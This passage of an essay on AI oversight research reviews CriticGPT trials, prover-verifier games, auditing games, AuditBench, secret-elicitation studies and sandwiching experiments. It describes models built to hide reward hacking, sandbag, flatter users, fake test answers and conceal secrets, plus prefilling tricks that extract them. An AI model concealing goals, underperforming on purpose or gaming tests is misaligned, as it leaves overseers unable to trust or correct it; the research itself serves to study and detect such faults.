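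CriticGPT missed inserted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT by scale alone would have taken a model with about 30 times as much initial training. Both models caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. According to the researchers, they caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know the relevant software libraries or because the bugs were hard.

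The number of comments matters because it works like a threshold. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug and also more likely to include false ones. They used this to build an adjustable critic, which produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticised

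A higher weight gives longer critiques that catch more flaws but also invent more. The researchers could measure this trade-off across the full range of weights, but they did not know which weight would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a separate model for each weight, which was too expensive.

Human reviewers also received critiques from CriticGPT as first drafts to edit. They often deleted comments and occasionally added their own. The edited critiques covered serious problems much better than critiques people wrote alone, and about as well as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. No setting of CriticGPT alone could match this combination of coverage and accuracy. This is the study's best evidence that assistance helped people tell real problems from false ones, since merely lowering their threshold for reporting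 a problem would have added false reports along with real ones.

In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. Most did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the answers that poorly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The answers also had no planted flaws to check the critiques against, so nobody knows how often contractors agreed only because a critique was convincing.

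### The test of human accuracy

McAleese and colleagues separately tested whether critiques help reviewers choose between programs, because a reviewer who lists more bugs does not necessarily make better choices. They used competitive programming problems, where automatic checks can decide whether a program works, and collected pairs of programs from the same model, one that passed the checks and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program, with or without critiques of both, and could not run the code.

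Leike calls this "the real test". People with critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. He calls the result inconclusive, while the paper he co-wrote with McAleese and colleagues calls the results "broadly negative". Leike's wording is more accurate about whether critiques can help at all, because a noisy test can miss a real effect, but the paper's wording better describes whether this critic was ready to use on such problems.

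McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contest was uneven. They needed problems hard enough to challenge people, so they had to let the model attempt each one many times before it produced a working program, but the critic had only one attempt to explain what was wrong. The critic was also an early version that did not search for the best critique. Critiques of the working program could also have made the task harder, since any serious bug they reported in it was probably false.

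The model itself made the mistakes in the failing programs, whereas people inserted the bugs in the main experiment. That might explain the weaker result, but the problems, the critic and the reviewers' task also differed. Leike hoped that a stronger critic would show a clearer effect. He later reported little progress from Anthropic, but on tasks without clear right answers, so his report does not settle whether a stronger critic would help here.

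### Unnatural and easy flaws

A trial with planted flaws measures how well people find the kind of flaw that editors plant. When Leike showed the 2022 results in his February 2023 talk, an audience member remarked that the planted flaws looked easier to find than the model's accidental ones. Leike agreed that people sometimes introduce flaws that are not hard to find.

One remedy he proposed is to have people look for the planted flaws first and discard any they find. This makes the trial harder, but it also changes the measured benefit of assistance. Suppose editors plant 100 flaws. Half are obvious, and an unassisted reviewer finds each of them 90% of the time. The others are subtle, and the reviewer finds each of them 10% of the time. An assistant raises the second figure to 30% and does not change the first. In a trial with all 100 flaws, detection rises from 50% to 60%. If researchers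 first drop every flaw that one unassisted reviewer finds, about 50 remain, nearly all of them subtle, and detection rises from 18% to 36%. The same assistant appears to increase detection by a fifth in one trial and to double it in the other, so researchers need to report how they selected the flaws.

Filtering against a critic creates a similar problem when researchers compare critics. If editors keep bugs because one critic missed them, that critic will look worse on those bugs than on a fresh set. The contractors in the CriticGPT study worked against ChatGPT for much of the training data and an early CriticGPT for much of the rest, so at least the disadvantage did not fall entirely on one side.

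McAleese and colleagues also tested their critics on natural bugs, taken from answers that a contractor had rated badly with a clear explanation. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on the natural bugs, compared with more than 80% on the inserted ones. The natural set is also biased, because it contains only bugs that somebody had already caught. Neither set includes the natural bugs that everyone missed, which are the most important ones for oversight to find.

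### Assistants that recognise tampering

An assistant might also find a planted flaw without understanding the error. At Leike's 2023 talk, somebody pointed out that an edit can disturb the statistical pattern of a text, and that a model might detect this disturbance. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, though he did not know how serious it would be in practice. He said that if models plant the flaws, an evaluator could ask the assistant whether a model seems to have been told to put a mistake in the answer, and the assistant might have a good sense of that. Outside the trial nobody has edited the answers, so an assistant that could only detect edits would be useless there.

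Requiring evaluators to name the flaw gives some protection against an assistant that only detects edits, because the evaluators must then know what is wrong. But such an assistant could still lead them to the flaw by pointing to the edited line. Researchers could test for this by adding a third version of each answer, with a harmless edit about the same size as the flaw. If assisted evaluators flag the harmless edits more often than the originals, some of the assistant's apparent skill at finding flaws is only an ability to detect edits.

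McAleese and colleagues looked for such giveaways by training separate models to detect whether code had been altered. Small models struggled, so the inserted bugs left no obvious trace, but larger models did better. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If the critics had mainly relied on the same traces as the detector, they should have missed most of these bugs. The finding also complicates comparisons between what a model can detect and what it can explain, a difference known as the discriminator-critique gap.

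### Critics tested on familiar flaws

Leike named another weakness of the CriticGPT results in his 2024 talk. The researchers had trained the critic on bugs that contractors inserted and tested it on new bugs from the same source, so he thought it was bound to do well. The new bugs reflected the same contractor habits as the bugs used in training.

The study contains direct evidence of this effect. The version of CriticGPT without the search for the best critique did better against ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. On natural bugs it could overlook more serious problems than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had also received more training. Adding the search made critiques longer and improved results on both kinds of bug.

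A team can guard against this by training a critic on flaws from one group of editors and testing it on flaws from another, or on different types of flaw. Switching editors only removes the quirks of individual editors. If every editor tends to insert a wrong index or remove a safety check, and none thinks of breaking the timing between two parts of a program, a critic can pass the test without ever having seen a timing bug.

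### Flaws written by models

McAleese and colleagues propose training models to plant flaws, as does Leike. Such a model could learn to plant flaws that are both subtle and severe, and they might look more like the mistakes of the AI systems that people need to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built one in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, though their main aim was to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check.

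They set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do so. Each round begins with a new verifier, which learns from solutions by the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then starts again from its original state and trains against this verifier. The game has two goals:

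- Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier always accepts them.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both goals hold. The proof assumes that provers can follow any strategy, which real networks cannot do, so in practice the researchers looked for improvement and did not expect perfection.

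Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". Later ones were harder to fault. In a typical example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution explains each step sensibly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons rather than three and pay $100 each rather than $75. When GPT-4 graded the solutions piece by piece, the lowest grade stayed low from round to round while the average rose, which is consistent with the errors shrinking to a single place.

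Here too, there was a risk that a judge would recognise the author instead of the error. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell almost perfectly whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky prover. A verifier can exploit such a difference in style without learning anything about mathematics. In the last round the small model could do little better than guess, but only with one of the reward formulas tried. With another, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

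### The human trial of the prover-verifier game

The main human trial tested the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers randomly assigned them correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. Nobody worked for more than four hours in total or learned whether their judgements were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

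People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems as training went on, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and more of them were correct, though it solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness.

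Leike was surprised that training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check. The problems have known answers, so the result does not rely on any assumption about planted flaws. However, it depends on the time limit, since most adults could check school mathematics reliably without one. The researchers also studied only one set of problems.

The evidence that people find the sneaky prover's flaws hard to spot is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and fell in later rounds, as the researchers had hoped. But everyone judged the rounds in order over a month, so they were also more tired of the task by the later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data and call the pilot potentially flawed. Fatigue is the more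 worrying explanation, because learning would normally have made people more accurate. Showing the rounds in random order would have separated the effect of fatigue from that of harder-to-spot flaws.

Researchers can use this recipe directly only where they have trusted answers, because it rewards the sneaky prover for solutions known to be wrong. On open-ended tasks, they need another way to confirm that a planted flaw made the answer worse, such as having the model describe the change clearly enough for a person to check it.

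### From short answers to long agent runs

In all these experiments, people judged fairly short pieces of work. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread across many lines or several files. They warned that their setting resembled the ChatGPT of the time rather than the agents expected in the future.

Planting a flaw in a long agent run is harder than planting one in a short program, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent checks a backup at step 12 of 200, and an editor changes the record to show the agent deleting the backup instead. If the agent restores a file from that backup at step 90, an assistant could find the flaw by noticing the contradiction. To avoid this, the editor would have to rewrite everything that follows, or let the agent continue from the altered step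 and record what it does.

Staged tests of AI models have a related problem, because they may not look like real use. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed work on a "realism win rate", which measures how easily staged audits of a model can be told from real interactions. The researchers used it to test whether access to resources from real deployments made the audits more realistic. A similar check for planted flaws would show judges one planted and one natural flaw and ask them to guess which was planted. If they were right about half the time, the planted flaws would at least be hard to tell from natural ones, although a critic might still notice a difference that the judges had missed.

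## Testing whether oversight finds faults known to be in the model

A trial with planted flaws shows how many flaws people find with an assistant's help, but it doesn't show whether the assistant could have reported more. If an assistant's critiques identify 50 out of 100 planted bugs, the underlying model may be unable to detect the other 50, in which case developers need a more capable model. Or it may be able to detect them but not report them, in which case developers need a better way to get it to report what it can detect. Researchers investigate this by comparing the flaws a model reports in an answer with the flaws they can train it to detect. They also build models with a known fault and check whether an auditor can uncover it.

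### The discriminator-critique gap

In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike described the first comparison in four steps:

1. Researchers collect pairs of answers in which one is worse because somebody planted a flaw in it.
2. They train a copy of the model as a discriminator, which only has to label each answer flawed or sound, and measure its accuracy on new answers.
3. They ask the same base model, or its RLHF version, to critique each answer, and count how often the critique names the flaw.
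4. They put the two results on a common scale and subtract the second from the first.

A large gap means the model can detect many problems it does not mention when asked. Leike considered a small gap somewhat reassuring, even against sabotage. If one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, a second copy should be able to recognise it, and a small gap suggests that the second copy would report it.

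A discriminator's accuracy and a critic's success rate need a common scale because a discriminator guessing at random is right half the time, while a critic guessing at random almost never names the right flaw. Suppose a discriminator is 80% accurate on 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, and critiques name the flaw in 50 of the flawed ones. Subtracting 50 from 80 gives a gap of 30 points, which is too large. Researchers can instead turn the critiques into verdicts by calling an answer flawed whenever a person accepts the critique. If people accept only those 50 critiques and critiques of 10 sound answers, the verdicts are right for 50 flawed answers and 90 sound ones, or 70% overall, and the gap is 10 points.

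### The 2022 measurements

Saunders and colleagues solved the problem of scale by using both abilities to choose between answers. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the discriminator picked the better one. Separately, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe problem. They then measured how often each choice beat an ordinary single answer. If the single answer is the first of the pair, half of the comparisons are ties, and

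win rate = 1/4 + a/2

where a is how often the method picks the better answer. Random picking gives 50% and perfect picking gives 75%. A discriminator that is right 80% of the time would score 65%, critiques that are right 70% of the time would score 60%, and the gap would be 5 points.

The researchers trained each model on all the tasks together, so the discriminator and the critic had the same underlying abilities. They tested five models on summaries and on several artificial tasks for which a program could check both answers and critiques. The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of logical conditions holds. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

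A negative gap means that a model explains flaws better than it detects them, which seems impossible. Saunders and colleagues suspect that it comes from how they measured critiques. If the model guesses that the fourth digit of a sum is wrong, the checker rejects that critique if the digit is right. The model can therefore offer low-confidence critiques, because the checker removes the wrong ones, but nothing corrects its guesses when it acts as the discriminator.

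As models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same, because larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers but also became better at detecting poor answers. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but apparently not enough to match the discriminator. On most of the artificial tasks the gap may have shrunk as models got larger, although it grew on RACE.

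In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the gap surprisingly small and reported that his team had since struggled to produce a clear one, even on a code dataset made for the purpose. He asked why hidden knowledge was so hard to demonstrate if it was a large problem, but he also found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size. That worry deserves more weight, because people could check these summaries fairly easily and the models had only learned to imitate human-written critiques. Reinforcement learning would have given them more opportunity to learn which problems people reward them for mentioning.

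### Whether a discriminator finds everything the model knows

The gap measures unreported information only if training a discriminator brings out all the information the model has about a flaw. Leike argued that it should, because training can adjust every part of the model and so can use the information wherever it is. He gave an unrealistically simple example in which a single neuron tracks whether code is bad. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining neurons that do not track this, so 20 examples would be enough to find the right neuron among a million.

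The argument is weaker if the discriminator's labels do not match the knowledge researchers are looking for. McAleese and colleagues, for example, trained their discriminators only to predict whether a program had been altered, and the unaltered programs could contain bugs too. A model could detect a bug but fail to identify whether a contractor had inserted it. Writing a critique also lets a model work through the code line by line, so it may find a bug it had not detected beforehand.

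A discriminator can also score well without finding flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that theirs might have recognised which labeller wrote a summary from its style, and learned that some labellers write worse summaries. The gap would then include "knowledge" that no critique of the summary could express. Some real knowledge is also hard to put into words. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photograph does not show a dog.

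Filan's concern about critiques that merely sound good applies to discriminators too, because a discriminator trained on people's judgements may only learn what looks wrong to them. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered. A discriminator would not learn to detect it from human labels, but a critic might point it out in a way that people could confirm. Planted flaws avoid part of this problem, because the label does not depend on anyone noticing the flaw.

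For these reasons, a gap of zero does not show that a model's output includes all the information it has. If a team holds the discriminator fixed and changes how it trains the critic, any change in the gap comes from the critiques. The discriminator's contribution is a rough estimate of how much the critiques could still improve.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test oversight more directly by putting a fault into the model. Leike proposed to Filan that researchers train a deceptive model and see whether oversight flags it, or how much effort it takes to build one that oversight misses. In an auditing game, one group builds a model with a fault, and people who do not know what the fault is try to find it.

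Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They built a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting weaknesses in how the score is calculated. They then trained the model to conceal this objective under questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective. This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often they would. Even if the teams were equally capable and worked independently, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

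*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. In a practice round, the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two sandbagging and three unmodified, on eight tasks. The builders made only a token effort to fool the auditors, since the round was meant to check the procedure. Including unmodified models let the researchers count false accusations, as unaltered answers do in a trial with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, in which auditors can only send text to a model and read its replies, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

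Once a team learns the answer, it cannot replay the game with a different tool. Researchers who want to compare many tools therefore need many models, or auditors that start each game with no memory of the last one.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and used an AI investigator to examine them. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases.

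The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into models. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had displayed it. Both kinds often produced confessions when asked, so the researchers used an automated system to elicit confessions and had another model rewrite them as replies that revealed nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies and the other half with a method called KTO, which also pushed the models away from the original confessions and made confessions less frequent. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of training them and the two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

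The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, in most trials, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a classifier decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the tools are meant to get around the training against confessions. Prefilling makes the model continue an answer that the investigator has begun, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion gives it plain text to continue outside any conversation. The investigator used these tools poorly on its own, so the researchers also tested versions in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

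| Addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, were less useful overall but helped in some cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For the version trained on documents and then with the milder method of discouraging confessions, ordinary chat revealed this scepticism in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can label, raised the number to eight. The investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism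 of government, and so asked about AI policy. But text completion and prefilling with a helper each succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs.

How the researchers trained the models affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models trained with documents and the milder method, but in 22.2% on the hardest, models trained with conversations and KTO. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. White-box tools improved the average result on the easiest group and worsened it on both groups trained with KTO. Testing only the easiest group would therefore have led to recommending tools that give little or no benefit on the hardest group, or make results worse.

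Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to benefit from useful evidence, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the investigator examined a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool for making models more honest misled the investigator, because the altered models admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

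The success rates do not account for false accusations. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses out of ten do not lower the score. The investigator might also discover a real problem that Llama already had and receive no credit. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how reliable an audit of a released model would be.

### Models trained to keep a secret

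AuditBench's investigator had to work out what kind of fault it was looking for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made their auditor's task easier by telling it what kind of secret to expect. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, and the second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt. The third gave advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but claimed not to know the user's gender.

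The auditor was always a smaller model than the one it examined. When it asked directly, prefilling and user sampling let it recover the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. A typical prefilled answer began "My secret is:" and the model finished the sentence. These attacks worked less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking for it in another language improved the results. User sampling is based on a suggestion by Marks and colleagues that training may teach the model to keep the secret only when it writes as the assistant, so that it can still reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

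White-box tools also helped, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its internal activity may contain little trace of the secret for a tool to find.

### Whether built faults resemble natural ones

Researchers plant faults in a model so that they know what an audit should find. They can run the same audit many times, vary one thing at a time, and find out when a tool fails. When faults arise by accident, researchers learn only about the ones somebody eventually discovered, as with the natural bugs in the CriticGPT study.

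The main objection is that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Comparing internal activity before and after the narrow training revealed what the training had been about, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, since ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and objectives and should leave weaker, more scattered ones. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the fault.

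In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the secret word. When they added ten times as much unrelated data, the tools became less effective. The secret had not changed, so the earlier success was partly due to how they had trained the model.

Built faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Nobody trained GPT-4o to hide its sycophancy in April 2025, and some testers noticed that its behaviour was off after spending time with it. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess. A tool that fails on them might still find a fault that arose by accident, so results on built faults, good or bad, may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their training methods produces models most like future ones, and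 they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. If a tool ranks first on every kind, there is some reason to expect it to help with an unplanned fault. AuditBench found no such tool. Even text completion with a helper lost most of its advantage on the hardest models.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a fault that models already had instead of planting one. They used models from Chinese developers that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. For the answer key, they collected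 over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model verify them, so the key could contain errors that the two models share.

Some of the methods that worked on secrets deliberately built into models also worked here. One of the most effective was to give the model plain text to continue instead of a chat message. The text contained a censored AI's evasive answer, followed by the opening of a reply from an "Unbiased AI", which the model completed. Showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions helped, as did training it on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer.

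Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did almost as well as an uncensored one. This resembles a large discriminator-critique gap, because the models could recognise falsehoods that they still produced. The researchers showed this by asking the models directly, without training a discriminator. In 2022 Leike had asked why such a gap was so hard to find, and one likely reason is that nobody had trained his models to withhold anything.

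Censored models are still an imperfect substitute for accidental faults. Their developers trained them to avoid certain subjects, so the behaviour is natural only in the sense that the researchers studying it did not create it. Casademunt and colleagues also knew which subjects to ask about, whereas an auditor looking for an unplanned fault would first have to work out what to ask.

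## Sandwiching: checking non-experts against experts

Casademunt and colleagues could detect falsehoods from censored models because another model had supplied the facts. People who ask a model for advice on an unfamiliar subject have no such facts to check against, so they can't tell whether the model could have given a much better answer. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers put non-experts in this position, then use experts to assess how well they did.

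### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability at some task, which falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The model may have more factual knowledge than any of the experts but use it less reliably.

Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had read more medical research than any doctor, but also outdated studies and the guesses of strangers on the internet, and OpenAI had trained it to continue text, whether or not the result was good advice. A sandwiching experiment on this problem would have five steps:

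1. Researchers collect questions about symptoms and check that the model can answer them better than the non-experts but less reliably than clinicians.
2. Clinicians train a copy of the model with their own feedback, to show how good its advice can become.
3. Non-experts try to get equally good advice from another copy. They may question it, train it or use other models as helpers, but they may not consult clinicians or medical literature.
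4. Once the non-experts are satisfied, clinicians score the advice and compare it with that of the copy they trained themselves.
5. Researchers revise the method the non-experts used and repeat the experiment.

The second step separates a lack of ability from a failure of supervision. Suppose the clinicians' copy gives good advice on 85% of questions and the non-experts' copy on 70%. Better supervision could raise the non-experts' copy by up to 15 points. If the clinicians' copy also reached only 70%, the model would probably lack the knowledge, and no method of supervision would help much.

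The non-experts might begin by asking each question in many ways and accepting only answers that stay the same. This would filter out some guesses, but not a popular medical myth that the model repeats every time. In a call for research proposals, *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra lists more ambitious methods. Helper models could point out contradictions or fetch information, and researchers could split a hard judgement into smaller ones. Researchers could also train a model on judgements that people made after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test its answers against judgements that took five hours.

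### The 2022 experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the proposal, a simplified version tried at Anthropic. The paper describes the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers change the method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because in real use no expert would be there to correct them.

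Bowman and colleagues simplified the setup in two ways: participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and they used existing answer keys instead of experts. They tested participants on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which any educated reader of English can understand. To make QuALITY hard, they gave participants five minutes per question, although reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes. The model received the whole story.

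The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each question set. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 different ones without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter helpful assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. Participants could restart the conversation at any time, which helped because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. They stated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one.

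| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Four people alone, answers combined | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts with reasoning | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
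| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People working with the model beat the model's best result alone by nearly 10 points on both MMLU and QuALITY. If we cautiously count four people's answers to the same question as one, the 95% margin of error on a score of 75% is about 8.5 points, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The combined answers closed about half of the gap between the best model result and the experts on MMLU, and about 70% of it on QuALITY. The expert score for MMLU is only the dataset creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would score.

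Calibration error measures how far people's confidence is from their accuracy. If someone is 80% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, the error at that confidence level is 10 points. The researchers averaged this error over five confidence levels. With the model's help on MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, which brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

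The problem is clearest on the 84 MMLU questions where the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%. Only 81% of those answers were right. In the full design, the inner loop stops when the non-experts are convinced, so a group that is 99% sure but wrong about a fifth of the time will stop too early. In the medical example, it would approve the model before its advice was safe.

The participants' notes suggest why their confidence was more realistic on the stories. For those, they asked the model for exact quotations and searched the text to confirm them. On the exam questions, they had no text to search. They learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also asked about each option separately, restarting in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. This can reveal when the model is unsure, but it misses errors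 the model makes consistently.

Bowman and colleagues give six reasons not to rely on chat alone to supervise more capable systems. Besides the two simplifications and the confident errors, they note that people were shown the correct answers, so they didn't have to judge for themselves whether their method worked. Chat also draws out only the knowledge a model gives when asked, and multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task.

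The remaining reason is that the researchers excluded one participant from each group of five because these two people scored higher without help (84% and 89%) than the model did. This is defensible, since they did not count as non-experts in the required sense. But they were also the participants most likely to abandon a correct answer because of the model. With them included, the average score without help would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

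### Supervising the model or filling its gaps

A person and a model together can outperform either one alone even if the person does not supervise the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. A model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others without judging whether it is right, the pair scores 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, which is close to the MMLU result.

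Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias* and found signs of this strategy. On MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model, and the same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. However, people probably talk for longer about harder questions, which would weaken this evidence. The strategy also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where few people would know an answer before consulting the text. But it does make the MMLU result a potentially poor guide to how people would cope with a model that can answer every question they can.

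Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a trial in which prior knowledge would be of little use. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly. They also taught participants the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in 2022.

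Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by always copying its answer. They followed it less often when it was wrong, and they reached the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong alone. In 20 of those conversations, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. But the overall score implies that participants also rejected roughly 100 correct answers.

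In a second trial, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Participants without suggestions scored 74% and those with suggestions scored 73%, not a significant difference. Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

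Experts in each field helped to write the questions for this trial and verified the answers. They also judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its suggestions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Their judgement was a poor guide to whether the suggestions helped, which is a good reason to run such trials with actual non-experts.

Neither trial counts against sandwiching as a way of measuring progress, because the researchers needed expert-checked answers to see that these forms of assistance had failed. The trials also show that a sandwiching study should compare its participants with someone who always copies the model. Without that comparison, a rise from 55% to 71% would look like a success, even though copying would have scored 75%.

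### Objections to relying on experts

In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike called sandwiching experiments interesting but named several fundamental problems, including that experts are sometimes wrong. As with raters, random mistakes only shrink the measured gap between two methods, but shared mistakes can reverse it. If clinicians and the model both learned an error from the same textbooks, non-experts who accept the error will be marked right and those who reject it will be marked wrong.

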